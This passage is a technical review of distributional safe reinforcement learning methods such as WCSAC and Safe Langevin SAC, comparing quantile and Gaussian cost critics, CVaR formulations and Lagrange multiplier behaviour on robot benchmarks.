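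These errors can also build up, because each prediction becomes part of the target for an earlier state. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to a training rule that treats the network's outputs as possible costs, which is reasonable for quantiles but wrong for expectiles or Huber quantiles. When they trained on expectiles this way, the predicted distribution shrank towards a single point with successive updates. They add a step called imputation, which finds a set of costs consistent with the predicted statistics, and build the targets from those costs. On a chain of 15 states, imputation greatly reduced the error of Huber quantiles too.

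Yang and colleagues acknowledge the bias and suggest adding imputation to WCSAC-IQN, but leave measuring and correcting the bias to future work. The choice of κ is also unresolved. In *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (2024), Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues note that people often set κ by rule of thumb or search, and propose a related loss that helps to set it from the noise in the predictions.

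### A thin tail

Even without smoothing, a quantile critic is approximate. The Gaussian critic's recursions for the mean and variance are exact, but Rowland and colleagues prove that no exact recursion exists for a finite set of quantiles. They also show that the average error has a bound inversely proportional to the number of quantiles, but this bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1 per step and 200 quantiles, the bound is about 300, although no discounted cost return can exceed 100. Rowland and colleagues report that the learned distributions are nevertheless often accurate.

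The extreme tail is the hardest part to learn because few samples fall there. If the replay buffer holds 1,000 visits to similar situations, only 100 of them fall in the worst 10% of outcomes and only ten in the worst 1%. The network has to fill the gaps by interpolating from nearby fractions and states, which can smooth away a sudden jump like the one at the blind corner. New tail samples also become rarer as the policy improves, because a safer robot has fewer accidents.

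Poor estimates of a distribution's tails can also distort its estimated mean. Rowland and colleagues built a five-state problem in which two actions lead to random rewards with long tails in opposite directions. The estimated quantiles left out so much of the tails that the agent preferred the action with the lower mean. WCSAC-IQN also averages quantiles to estimate the mean when α = 1, so its risk-neutral version could have the same error.

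### SpyGame

Yang and colleagues invented a toy problem called SpyGame to test the two critics on costs with a known distribution. An agency sends a spy on a series of missions and picks a boldness $a$ between 0 and 1 for each. On average, bolder missions gather more useful information, which is the reward, but also leave more traces, which are the cost. The reward is uniformly random between $-0.25 + a$ and $0.75 + a + 0.5a^2$, and the cost is uniformly random between $0.5a$ and $1.5a$.

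In Spy-Unimodal, each spy completes 100 missions with a cost limit of 25. The total cost is a sum of many independent amounts, so its distribution is nearly Gaussian, with a single peak. In Spy-Bimodal, the limit is 15, and a spy must retire after five missions unless the average reward so far exceeds 0.15. Spies who retire early have a low total cost and the others have a much higher one, so the distribution has two peaks.

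Yang and colleagues trained small networks for 30,000 steps and tested each final policy over 10,000 episodes. At α = 1, both critics gave a mean cost about at the limit in both games. At α = 0.1 in the single-peaked game, both kept CVaR within the limit, but the quantile version was less conservative and came closer to it. In the two-peaked game at α = 0.1, only the Gaussian version exceeded the limit.

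Yang and colleagues also varied α, with five training runs per setting. In the two-peaked game, the Gaussian version was safe for α between 0.7 and 1 and increasingly unsafe below that. The quantile version was safe at every level, but with smaller α its results varied more between runs and its CVaR fell further below the limit than necessary. They connect this to earlier evidence that quantile methods capture the mean of a distribution better than its finer features.

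The quantile critic clearly does better than the Gaussian one in SpyGame, but the Gaussian's shape may not be the reason. Even a spy who always takes the safest option fails the reward test only 22.5% of the time, so more than three quarters of spies go on to the costly outcome. When a high cost is that common, the Gaussian formula at α = 0.1 overestimates CVaR, provided the mean and variance are right and the spies who continue all take similar risks. The Gaussian version should then have been too cautious, but it was unsafe, which suggests that its critic had also learned the wrong mean or variance, or that something else went wrong in training.

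### Three robot tasks

The 2022 paper's main experiment covers StaticEnv, with a cost limit of 8, and the Safety Gym tasks PointGoal1 and CarButton1, each with a limit of 25. Yang and colleagues trained every method with ten random seeds, for 1.5 million steps in StaticEnv and 4.5 million in each of the other two tasks. They then ran each final policy for 100 episodes, for a total of 1,000 test episodes per method and task.

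Each cell of the table gives the mean return, the mean cost and the CVaR of the cost at α = 0.5, all undiscounted. PPO-Lagrangian is on-policy and limits the expected cost with a multiplier. The Gaussian version at α = 1 is the same as SAC-Lagrangian.

| Method | PointGoal1 (limit 25) | StaticEnv (limit 8) | CarButton1 (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 28.85 / 62.77 / 71.59 | 0.87 / 18.53 / 19.11 | 21.36 / 201.06 / 247.13 |
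| CPO | 21.48 / 42.99 / 50.39 | −0.63 / 9.25 / 14.71 | 3.62 / 80.16 / 116.31 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.81 / 24.47 / 30.11 | −0.76 / 6.31 / 8.93 | 0.45 / 26.18 / 35.09 |
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 23.08 / 40.39 / 61.19 | 0.75 / 8.04 / 13.42 | 11.45 / 65.03 / 80.86 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 19.50 / 37.23 / 38.29 | 0.66 / 6.16 / 7.30 | 7.06 / 58.51 / 62.97 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 15.46 / 23.41 / 28.74 | 0.46 / 7.83 / 9.61 | 1.40 / 24.02 / 32.34 |
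| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 9.23 / 20.80 / 22.60 | 0.40 / 5.10 / 7.18 | 0.64 / 15.95 / 20.13 |

Only the two quantile versions met their own limits in all three tasks, and only the α = 0.5 version kept CVaR at that level within the limit in all of them.

The PointGoal1 results separate the effect of the critic from that of risk aversion. At α = 1, the Gaussian and quantile versions both limit the mean cost, so neither is risk-averse. Replacing the Gaussian critic with the quantile critic at this setting cut the mean cost by 42%, from 40.39 to 23.41, and CVaR by 53%, from 61.19 to 28.74, but also reduced the return by 33%. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 with the quantile critic cut CVaR by a further 21% and the mean cost by a further 11%, while the return fell by another 40%.

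Most of the improvement in safety therefore came from replacing the critic. Lowering α did affect the tail in particular, since CVaR fell by more than the mean, but it required a large sacrifice. The quantile version at α = 1 had a CVaR of 28.74, only 3.74 above the limit, and training with the lower α reduced it to 22.60, further than the limit required.

PPO-Lagrangian has no distributional critic and doesn't try to limit the tail, yet on PointGoal1 it had a higher return than the quantile version at α = 1, with almost the same costs. So a learned distribution wasn't necessary to meet a limit on the mean cost there. It did help the off-policy method, whose mean cost had settled at 40 with an ordinary cost critic. In StaticEnv, PPO-Lagrangian had a much lower return than the quantile version at α = 1 (−0.76 against 0.46). Yang and colleagues say that the on-policy methods needed more time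 to converge there.

On CarButton1, the quantile versions stayed within their cost limits but hardly did the task, with returns of 1.40 and 0.64 compared with 21.36 for plain SAC. SAC's return is an unfair target because it came with a mean cost of 201, and the best return that a safe policy could earn is unknown. Still, a return near zero means that the robot mostly learned to avoid cost by not pressing buttons. The Gaussian versions kept more of the return but incurred more than twice the permitted cost.

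The Gaussian critic performed better in StaticEnv. At α = 0.5, both versions met the limit with nearly the same CVaR (7.30 for the Gaussian critic and 7.18 for the quantile critic), but the Gaussian version earned 0.66 and the quantile version 0.40.

The CVaR figures deserve some caution because several are suspiciously close to the mean. In StaticEnv, plain SAC had a mean cost of 18.53 and a CVaR of 19.11 at α = 0.5, so the better half of its episodes must have had an average cost of nearly 18. In the 2021 experiment on the same map, almost all of SAC's cost came from the worse half of its runs. The robot starts at a random spot and should often have a clear path to the goal, which fits the older figures better. The calculation may have averaged costs over several episodes before ranking them, which would hide part of the tail, but the paper describes a plain average over the worst 500 runs.

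### Why the Gaussian versions stayed unsafe

Yang and colleagues examined the safety multiplier, λ, to find the cause. With the Gaussian critic, λ quickly settled at a small value on PointGoal1 and CarButton1, although the robots were still far over the cost limit. A small, stable λ normally means that the predicted cost is within the limit. The critic had evidently underestimated the cost of an unsafe policy, so the pressure to reduce cost disappeared and the policy stopped improving. With the quantile critic, λ swung widely early in training and then settled once the policy was safe.

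This explains how the policies stayed unsafe, but not why the critic was wrong. The paper's histograms show that the costs on these tasks are far from Gaussian. That could matter at α = 0.5, but it can't explain the failure at α = 1, where the algorithm uses only the predicted mean, not the variance. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that quantile regression improves exploration and prevents overfitting, but no experiment in the paper tests this in isolation.

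Other differences between the two critics could matter. The Gaussian critic's mean network has a squared-error loss, so one large error produces a large step, while the quantile critic's steps are bounded. The Huber bias could also have helped, since it makes the quantile critic overestimate the mean of a rare cost and so keeps λ higher. However, the quantile version at α = 1 ended with mean costs only slightly below the limit in all three tasks, which argues against a large overestimate unless another error cancelled it. Training the same quantile network with κ close to zero would test the effect of this bias directly.

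Besides the lack of safety during training, Yang and colleagues name one other limitation: they have no proof that the algorithm converges.

The robot results provide little evidence about strong risk aversion, since the table stops at α = 0.5. For α = 0.1, the paper includes only plots of paths from StaticEnv, which also appear in a workshop summary by Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*. In these plots, the robot keeps well away from the hazard, but it also does so with the Gaussian version at α = 0.1 on the same map. Tetteh and Fleming later measured the worst 10% of episodes on harder tasks.

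## Risk of an action and risk of an episode

The cost critic in WCSAC predicts the discounted cost that follows an action in a given state. A person who sets a limit usually means it to apply to the undiscounted cost of whole episodes, over all the situations in which an episode can start. Tetteh and Fleming describe the risks used in training and in evaluation as "related but not interchangeable". A policy can meet a limit on one and break the corresponding limit on the other.

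### The timing of costs

With a discount factor of 0.99, Yang and colleagues convert a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode into a discounted limit of about 2.5, assuming equal cost at every step. Real costs come in bursts, and the discounted cost, measured from the start of the episode, depends heavily on when they occur. If a robot spends the first 25 steps in a hazard, the discounted cost is about 22. If it spends 25 steps there starting at step 500, the discounted cost is only 0.15. Even a robot that is unsafe for the entire second half of the episode has a discounted cost of 0.65, well below the limit of 2.5.

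WCSAC partly avoids this problem because it checks the limit in states from the replay buffer, although the constraint in the paper applies to initial states. Yang and colleagues argue that this substitution is valid with strong discounting or very long episodes, because every visited state can then count as an initial state. The buffer also contains states that older policies visited, but Yang and colleagues expect this mismatch with the current policy to shrink during training. They also say the substitution works well in practice even when these conditions don't hold.

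For average cost, a short calculation supports them. Let $c_k$ be the cost at step $k$ of an episode with $T$ steps. The discounted future cost, averaged over all the states in the episode, is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k=n}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-n}c_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \frac{1-\gamma^{k+1}}{1-\gamma}\,c_k.$$

After the first few hundred steps, the fraction on the right is close to 100, so each unit of cost adds about 0.1 to the average regardless of exactly when it occurs. The burst at step 500 now gives about 2.5, which matches the converted limit. The burst at the start gives only 0.3, because few states come before it. Averaging over visited states therefore makes the equal-cost assumption mostly unnecessary, except for accidents early in an episode.

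The same conversion works less well for CVaR. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds roughly to a horizon of 100 steps. Suppose that in each stretch of 100 steps, a robot has an independent 10% chance of an accident with 5 unsafe steps. At α = 0.1, the CVaR for one stretch is 5, twice the converted limit. But an episode contains ten stretches, and few episodes have more than two accidents. The worst tenth of episodes have an average cost of about 14, well below the limit of 25. A constraint based on a short-horizon critic would therefore rule out this policy even though it is tail-safe.

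### Averaging over layouts hides the tail

Averaging over states can also make a policy look safer than it is. In Safety Gym, the layout changes with every episode, and some layouts are more dangerous than others. Let $X$ be the layout and $C$ the episode cost. The following derivation isn't in the WCSAC papers, but it needs only the minimum formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C \mid X)\big] = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\min_t\Big\{t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(C-t)_+ \mid X]\Big\}\Big] \le \min_t\Big\{t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(C-t)_+]\Big\} = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C).$$

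Each per-layout CVaR uses the best threshold $t$ for that layout, while the episode CVaR uses one threshold for all layouts. Sharing a threshold can't lower the minimum, so the average of the per-layout CVaRs can understate the episode CVaR but never overstate it.

Suppose every episode has a cost of 0 in half the layouts and 40 in the other half. The per-layout CVaRs are 0 and 40, so their average is 20. But the worst half of all episodes cost 40 each, so the episode CVaR at α = 0.5 is 40. The average would therefore meet a limit of 30 even though the episode CVaR exceeds it.

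In this example the average is 20, the mean cost, at every α. When the layout completely determines the cost, averaging turns a CVaR limit into a limit on the mean. A critic that predicts cost well from the state can therefore make α less effective. The critic also receives the current action as an input, so its CVaR excludes the randomness in choosing that action.

The formal definition of safety by Yang and colleagues is stricter than an average, since it requires the CVaR to be within the limit at every step. The layouts with a cost of 40 would violate this requirement, but meeting it doesn't always keep the CVaR over all episodes within the limit. Suppose that half the layouts always cost 10, while the other half cost 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 10 in both kinds of layout, so every layout meets a limit of 10. But the worst tenth of all episodes consists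 of 0.5% that cost 100 and 9.5% that cost 10, so the CVaR over all episodes is 14.5, which exceeds the limit.

### Static and nested CVaR

The user's question about the worst tenth of episodes concerns static CVaR, which applies the risk measure once, to the total cost from the start. Nested CVaR, also called dynamic CVaR, applies it again at every step:

$$D(s,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,c + \gamma D(s',a')\,\big].$$

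Here $D$ is already a risk-adjusted cost, so each step takes the tail of a quantity that was itself computed from tails. Ruszczyński introduced risk measures of this general kind in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), gave equations for solving problems that use them step by step, and proved that one of the solution methods converges.

Nested CVaR is convenient to compute but hard to interpret. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of a cost of 1 at each of ten steps, with no discounting. At α = 0.5, nested CVaR counts the bad outcome at every step, which gives 10, a total that occurs in only one episode in 1,024. Static CVaR averages the worst half of the totals, which gives about 6.2. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that nested measures are time-consistent, but static ones are often more intuitive.

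Time consistency means that a plan that is best at the start remains best as it unfolds. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) shows with a small example that static CVaR, also called average-value-at-risk, lacks this property. An agent can incur a cost of 0.5 to move to a state with no further cost, or wait at no cost. If it waits, it has a 50% chance of moving to a state where each step costs 1, and otherwise it faces the same choice again. There are two steps, the discount factor is 0.4 and α is 0.5.

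If the agent waits first, the bad half of outcomes has a discounted cost of 0.4. In the good half, incurring a cost at the second step adds 0.2 to the discounted cost, and waiting again adds nothing. Both plans have a CVaR of 0.4 from the start, because the good half is outside the tail either way. But once the agent is in the good half, incurring the cost has a CVaR of 0.5 and waiting has a CVaR of 0. A plan that is optimal from the start can therefore include an unnecessary cost at a later step.

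### What greedy choices optimise

The opposite mistake is to choose the action with the best tail from the current state when it worsens the tail of the whole episode. This is the mistake that matters for distributional learning, because many risk-averse algorithms learn a return distribution for each action and then pick the action with the best CVaR in the current state. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that this greedy rule does not always find the best policy for either static or nested CVaR.

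Their proof uses two small problems, shown here with example numbers. In one, an agent has a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1 immediately. If that fails, it can either try again with the same odds or accept a guaranteed reward of 0.05. With α = 0.4, the worst 40% of outcomes from trying again are all 0 at that point, so the greedy rule takes the 0.05. But from the start of the episode, a policy of trying again has only a 25% chance of ending with nothing. Its worst 40% of episodes have an average return of 0.375, compared with 0.05 under the greedy rule.

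In the other problem, the agent chooses at the start between a guaranteed 0.05 and the whole two-stage gamble. The greedy rule selects the gamble because its true CVaR, 0.375, is higher than 0.05. Under nested CVaR, the second stage is worth 0, which makes the whole gamble worth 0, so the best policy takes the 0.05. The greedy rule therefore misses the nested optimum here, as it missed the static optimum in the earlier problem.

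A further experiment by Lim and Malik shows that a greedy rule can be too cautious. An agent chooses three times in a row between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. If it has to make the same choice each time, the riskier reward is better for α above about 0.63. If the last choice is considered alone, the riskier reward is better only for α above about 0.83. For values of α in between, the greedy rule selects the safer reward at the last step because it doesn't take into account the rewards already collected.

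On the Atari game Asterix, an agent that chose actions greedily by CVaR at α = 0.25 achieved a worse CVaR than a risk-neutral agent. The comparison used three training runs per method and 30 million training steps, and Lim and Malik warn that longer training could change the result.

The proof doesn't cover WCSAC directly, because it concerns algorithms that choose from a finite list of actions and apply CVaR to the reward. WCSAC also differs in combining CVaR with the expected reward and a multiplier. But its actor makes much the same comparison, because it lowers the CVaR of future cost separately in each stored state. If one robot has had no unsafe steps and another has had 24, and they are now in the same position, WCSAC gives both the same action probabilities. They may need to act differently to meet a limit on total cost over the episode. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR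 MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), most policy-gradient methods for CVaR also have this limitation, since they consider only policies that depend on the current state.

### Adding past cost to the state

Bäuerle and Ott show what the policy needs to remember. Their method starts from the minimum formula, with both the policy and the threshold open to choice:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t \Big\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(C-t)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

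For a fixed $t$, the inner problem is to minimise an ordinary expectation, the average cost above a threshold. The policy can solve it if it knows the current state and how much of the threshold is left. Call the remainder $h$. It starts at $t$, and after a step with cost $c$ it becomes

$$h' = \frac{h-c}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by γ converts the remainder to its value at the next step, where discounting starts again. With $h = 10$, a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, the new value is about 9.09. Bäuerle and Ott prove that a policy using the full history can't do better than one using only the current state and this extra number.

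They can also avoid time inconsistency. If the decision-maker sets the threshold instead of α and updates it as costs occur, the plan that was best at the start stays best.

In their numerical example, a casino gambler starts with 5 units and makes five bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. At α of about 0.88, the best policy stakes everything each time and ends with either 160 units or nothing. At α = 0.025, it never bets. A policy for α of about 0.51 averaged 12.3 units over the worst 51% of simulated games, while the policy that always stakes everything averaged 0 over the same share.

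Finding the right threshold takes a lot of computation because each candidate value of $t$ requires solving a complete control problem. The outer function also need not be convex, so a search can stop at a local minimum. Lim and Malik add that an agent which learns from experience may have to see each transition many times with different thresholds. An off-policy algorithm could in principle reduce this repetition by relabelling stored transitions, since the new threshold follows directly from the old one and the cost.

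Lim and Malik propose a method that needs less computation. It learns one return distribution per state and action, as usual, but tracks the threshold while acting and picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall. They show that if the best policy needs only the current state, and some further conditions hold, its return distribution is a fixed point of their update. They leave open whether learning converges to that distribution. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) also objects that the method estimates its threshold from the learned distribution, so errors in that distribution can lead to the wrong policy.

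The same approach works for a limit on cost alongside a separate reward. A policy has a CVaR of at most $d$ exactly when some threshold $t$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)_+\big] \le \alpha\,(d-t).$$

With $d = 25$, α = 0.1 and $t = 15$, a policy is tail-safe if the part of its episode cost above 15 averages at most 1 over all episodes. This is an ordinary limit on an expectation. SAC-Lagrangian could therefore train for it without a distributional critic, if the policy and critics received the accumulated cost as an input and only cost above 15 counted. The designer would still have to search for a good $t$, and the multiplier would still not guarantee that the policy meets the limit.

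### Budgets and reward penalties

Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state. As Tetteh and Fleming describe it, the method aims for almost-sure safety, meaning that the probability of exceeding the budget is zero. In their adaptation, the remaining budget starts at 1 and falls by $c/d$ after each step with cost $c$, and a penalty replaces the task reward once the remaining budget is negative. The remaining budget carries the same information as Bäuerle and Ott's threshold when there is no discounting and the threshold starts at $d$. Almost-sure safety is stricter than a CVaR limit, which allows some episodes to exceed $d$. Tetteh and Fleming's own runs with a budget in the state failed on crowded navigation maps.

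In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) add the accumulated cost to the state and subtract a penalty from the reward when that cost passes the limit $d$. They divide each penalty by the accumulated discount factor to cancel the discounting, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. In the version they connect to CVaR, the total penalty for an episode with cost $C$ is $\lambda(C-d)_+$.

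They prove that the best policy under this penalty also has the highest return among policies that satisfy $\mathbb{E}[(C-d)_+] \le b$, for some $b$ that depends on λ. They call this a CVaR constraint, but it limits the average excess over $d$. By the minimum formula, it guarantees only that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d + \frac{b}{\alpha}.$$

With $d = 25$, $b = 0.5$ and α = 0.1, CVaR can be as high as 30. A designer who wants a CVaR of at most 25 would have to start the penalty at a lower cost, such as the threshold of 15 above. The designer also chooses λ rather than $b$, and so again has to find the right weight. Jiang and colleagues reduce λ during training when recent episodes have all stayed within the limit, but acknowledge that its starting value and minimum may need tuning for each task.

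Jiang and colleagues' version of soft actor-critic, Safe SAC, also checks each action by adding the cost so far to the predicted future cost. On a small grid map with a limit on expected cost, it met the limit, while two other constrained methods did not. For CVaR, they compared it with the 2021 version of WCSAC on a driving task called Merge, with five runs per method. Safe SAC was slightly better on both expected reward and expected cost. This is only weak evidence that remembering past cost improves control of the tail, because expected cost doesn't show how bad the worst episodes were.

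### Spectral risk with the same extra state

State augmentation also extends to spectral risk measures, which weight all the quantiles of the cost. Half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1, for example, is the minimum over $t$ of

$$0.5\,t + \mathbb{E}\big[\,0.5\,C + 5\,(C-t)_+\,\big].$$

For a fixed $t$, each unit of cost counts as 0.5 below the threshold and 5.5 above it. The policy still needs only the accumulated cost as an extra input. A mixture of several CVaRs has several thresholds, but the policy needs no further inputs to handle them, so the added difficulty is in the outer search.

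*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) develops online and offline actor-critic algorithms for risk of this kind. Kim and colleagues (2024) claim convergence guarantees for their safe reinforcement learning method in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*. WCSAC has no comparable proof. A simpler remedy is to leave the critic unchanged and adjust the safety multiplier using the observed costs of whole episodes.

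## Enforcing the limit during training

WCSAC adjusts λ using its critic's tail estimate, so errors in that estimate lead to errors in λ. Suppose the critic outputs half the true value everywhere. With a limit of 25 (undiscounted, for simplicity), a policy with a true CVaR of 40 gets an estimate of 20, so each update lowers λ by $5\eta$ when it should raise it by $15\eta$. The penalty weakens and the policy takes more risks until the estimate reaches 25 and the true CVaR reaches 50. λ then stops changing, and the training curves look as if the algorithm had met its limit. On PointGoal1, λ was similarly low and stable when training with the Gaussian critic produced unsafe policies.

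### Why the multiplier swings

Let $x_k$ be the risk signal at update $k$, and let the rule be $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda + \eta(x_k - d))$. Resetting a negative λ to zero can only increase it, so adding up $N$ updates gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(x_k - d) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_N - \lambda_0}{\eta N}.$$

As long as λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the signal averages at most $d$ in the long run, however badly the networks perform. But in WCSAC the signal is the critic's estimate of the risk, so the rule controls the average estimate and not the average risk.

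An average over training can also hide large swings. Suppose that the cost holds steady at λ = 1 and that each 0.1 above that lowers it by 1 per round. Suppose also that λ rises by 0.02 per round for each unit of cost above a limit of 25, and falls at the same rate below it. Starting from a cost of 45, λ and the cost then change as follows.

| Round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
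| Cost | 45 | 41 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 27 |
| λ | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

λ is highest when the cost first drops below the limit, because it has accumulated every violation up to then. The cost keeps falling to zero while λ slowly decreases, and by round 12 the policy exceeds the limit again with no penalty.

Real training adds delays, during which λ keeps moving in its old direction. A changed policy has to produce new episodes, and these have to make up enough of the replay buffer to affect the critic. If the slow copies move 0.5% of the way at each update, a correction takes a few hundred updates to pass through them.

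*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) cites these oscillations as a reason to avoid multipliers. A follow-up, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023), adds that WCSAC becomes overly conservative if it violates the limit heavily early in training. The multiplier can therefore end up too large as well as too small. One remedy is to update the multiplier with a PID controller, which also reacts to the current size of the violation and its rate of change. *SafeTAC* (Kim, Heo and Oh) notes that this reduces the oscillations but is sensitive to the controller's settings.

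### A multiplier driven by observed costs

The algorithm in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* keeps a list of the undiscounted costs of recent episodes and uses the CVaR of that list to update λ. The inequality above therefore applies to costs the robot actually incurred. The CVaR needs no conversion for discounting, and it reflects differences between layouts that an average over states hides.

The actor still depends on a cost critic, because its loss contains λ times the critic's CVaR estimate. Doubling λ can compensate for a critic that halves every cost, but no value of λ can steer the actor toward a safe action if the critic gives a dangerous one the same cost. Feedback is also slow, because a cost enters the list only when the episode ends. Since λ changes at every step, it is updated about 1,000 times using the same list of costs during a 1,000-step episode. The algorithm keeps λ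 fixed for the first 100,000 steps.

The cost critic is an implicit quantile network, as in the second WCSAC. The reward side is new. Three pairs of critics replace the usual single pair, and the target averages the lower prediction from each pair. Each reward critic, with parameters $\phi$ and loss $L$, follows the update

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,(\nabla L + a\,\zeta) + \sqrt{2\eta T^{-1}}\;\xi.$$

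Here $\zeta$ is a running average of past gradients scaled by their typical size, $a$ is the weight on $\zeta$, and $\xi$ is fresh standard normal noise. The update is a form of Langevin dynamics, which samples from a distribution by following a gradient with added noise. The noise is meant to keep the six critics different from one another and push them out of narrow minima of the loss, where a network may generalise poorly.

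The noise is tiny at the paper's setting of $T^{-1} = 10^{-8}$. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a common choice, it would move a weight by about 0.0000024 per update, or 0.0024 over a million updates. Replacing this optimiser with the standard AdamW optimiser lowered returns and made costs more variable. But the two optimisers also differ in how they use and clip gradients, and no experiment removes only the noise.

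### What its theorems cover

By the first theorem, if the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of $e$, its CVaR is off by at most $e/\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is $3.2e$ at α = 0.1. A designer could subtract this margin from the limit, but computing $e$ requires the true distribution. The experiments use the limit unchanged, and the justification given is that the critic's training loss is small. A small loss is weak evidence that $e$ is small, because the training targets come from a copy of the same critic and can share its errors.

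A second result is that keeping the predicted CVaR within $d$ keeps the true CVaR within $d + e/\sqrt{\alpha}$, while keeping the predicted mean within $d$ guarantees only that the true CVaR is within $(d+e)/\alpha$. A third is that the CVaR of the recent costs is never below their mean, so using the CVaR to update λ raises it faster or lowers it more slowly than using the mean. This inequality holds for any list of numbers, and a stricter limit on the mean would have a similar effect on λ.

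The last theorem bounds the probability that the cost exceeds the limit $d$. If the true CVaR is at most $d$ and costs in the tail follow a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, this probability is at most about $0.37\alpha$. Without the Pareto assumption, the bound rises to $\alpha$. In the two-step example from the section on CVaR, the best policy at $\alpha = 0.1$ exceeded its limit in 9.5% of episodes, compared with the 3.7% that the theorem would allow. None of the four results shows that training converges or that the final policy meets its limit.

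### Results in mean cost

The main experiments cover ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and a training risk level of α = 0.5. Each method had five seeds and 30 test episodes with deterministic actions. The table gives mean return and mean undiscounted cost, and its WCSAC results are for the quantile version.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | Safe Langevin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1707 / 13.7 | 2846 / 10.6 | 3104 / 3.6 |
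| HalfCheetah | 2777 / 7.2 | 2814 / 0.0 | 2828 / 0.0 |
| Walker2d | 2582 / 28.2 | 2705 / 29.1 | 3004 / 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 14.1 / 26.9 | 18.2 / 16.3 | 13.1 / 2.4 |
| Humanoid | 5142 / 0.3 | 2995 / 7.2 | 5184 / 0.0 |
| Hopper | 935 / 18.6 | 1040 / 15.4 | 1293 / 12.5 |
| CarCircle1 | 19.6 / 29.3 | 17.0 / 15.8 | 17.7 / 8.9 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.9 / 17.3 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 10.1 |
| PointCircle1 | 71.6 / 29.0 | 36.4 / 10.7 | 46.7 / 19.2 |
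| PointGoal1 | 15.0 / 20.0 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 16.9 |

By the paper's count, its algorithm has the lowest cost in seven of the ten tasks. One of the seven is a tie with WCSAC at zero, and on Hopper the margin is far smaller than the reported uncertainty (12.5 ± 23.4 against 15.4 ± 38.2). The lowest cost is also an odd criterion when every cost below 25 is acceptable. The algorithm has the highest return within the limit on four tasks, all of them running tasks. On PointCircle1, a risk-neutral multiplier method built on TD3, another off-policy actor-critic, had both a higher return (69.6) and a lower cost (4.0).

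The table does not include tail costs, although the algorithm is designed to control them. Some of the means are low enough to guarantee that the tail cost is within the limit of 25, because for nonnegative costs CVaR is at most the mean divided by α. At α = 0.5, a mean of 12.5 or less is sufficient. Safe Langevin meets this condition on seven tasks and WCSAC on six. At α = 0.1, the mean must be 2.5 or less, which Safe Langevin achieves only on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Humanoid. On the other tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes could be above or below the limit.

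In the driving simulator MetaDrive, every method's cost stayed above the limit of 0.1, with Safe Langevin's the closest. Other experiments varied parts of Safe Langevin. Lowering α reduced cost with little change in return, while with α = 1 the cost was often near or above the limit. The algorithm still performed well with a single pair of reward critics, so its results don't depend on having more networks. Training the cost critic with Langevin noise made it less stable. Safe Langevin took 6.57 hours to train for a million steps on Ant, compared with 6.28 for WCSAC and 5.56 for SAC-Lagrangian.

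The experiments omit the comparison most relevant to the multiplier, which would keep the rest of the algorithm but return to updating λ from the critic. The gains over WCSAC could therefore come from the observed costs, the reward critics, or both.

### Limiting each change to the policy

Kim and Oh's method solves a small constrained problem at each update instead of gradually adjusting a multiplier. It finds the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that keep predicted CVaR within the limit and stay close to the current policy. The policies that are close enough, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, form the trust region. If no policy in the region meets the limit, the update only reduces CVaR, regardless of reward.

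The original version, TRC, needs fresh data for each update. The off-policy version reuses old data, which raises the problem of predicting the tail cost of a policy that has never acted. Let π be the current policy, π′ a candidate, and μ the older policies that filled the buffer. For the mean discounted cost return $J_C$, Kim and Oh use the approximation

$$J_C(\pi') \approx J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}\,A_C(s,a)\right].$$

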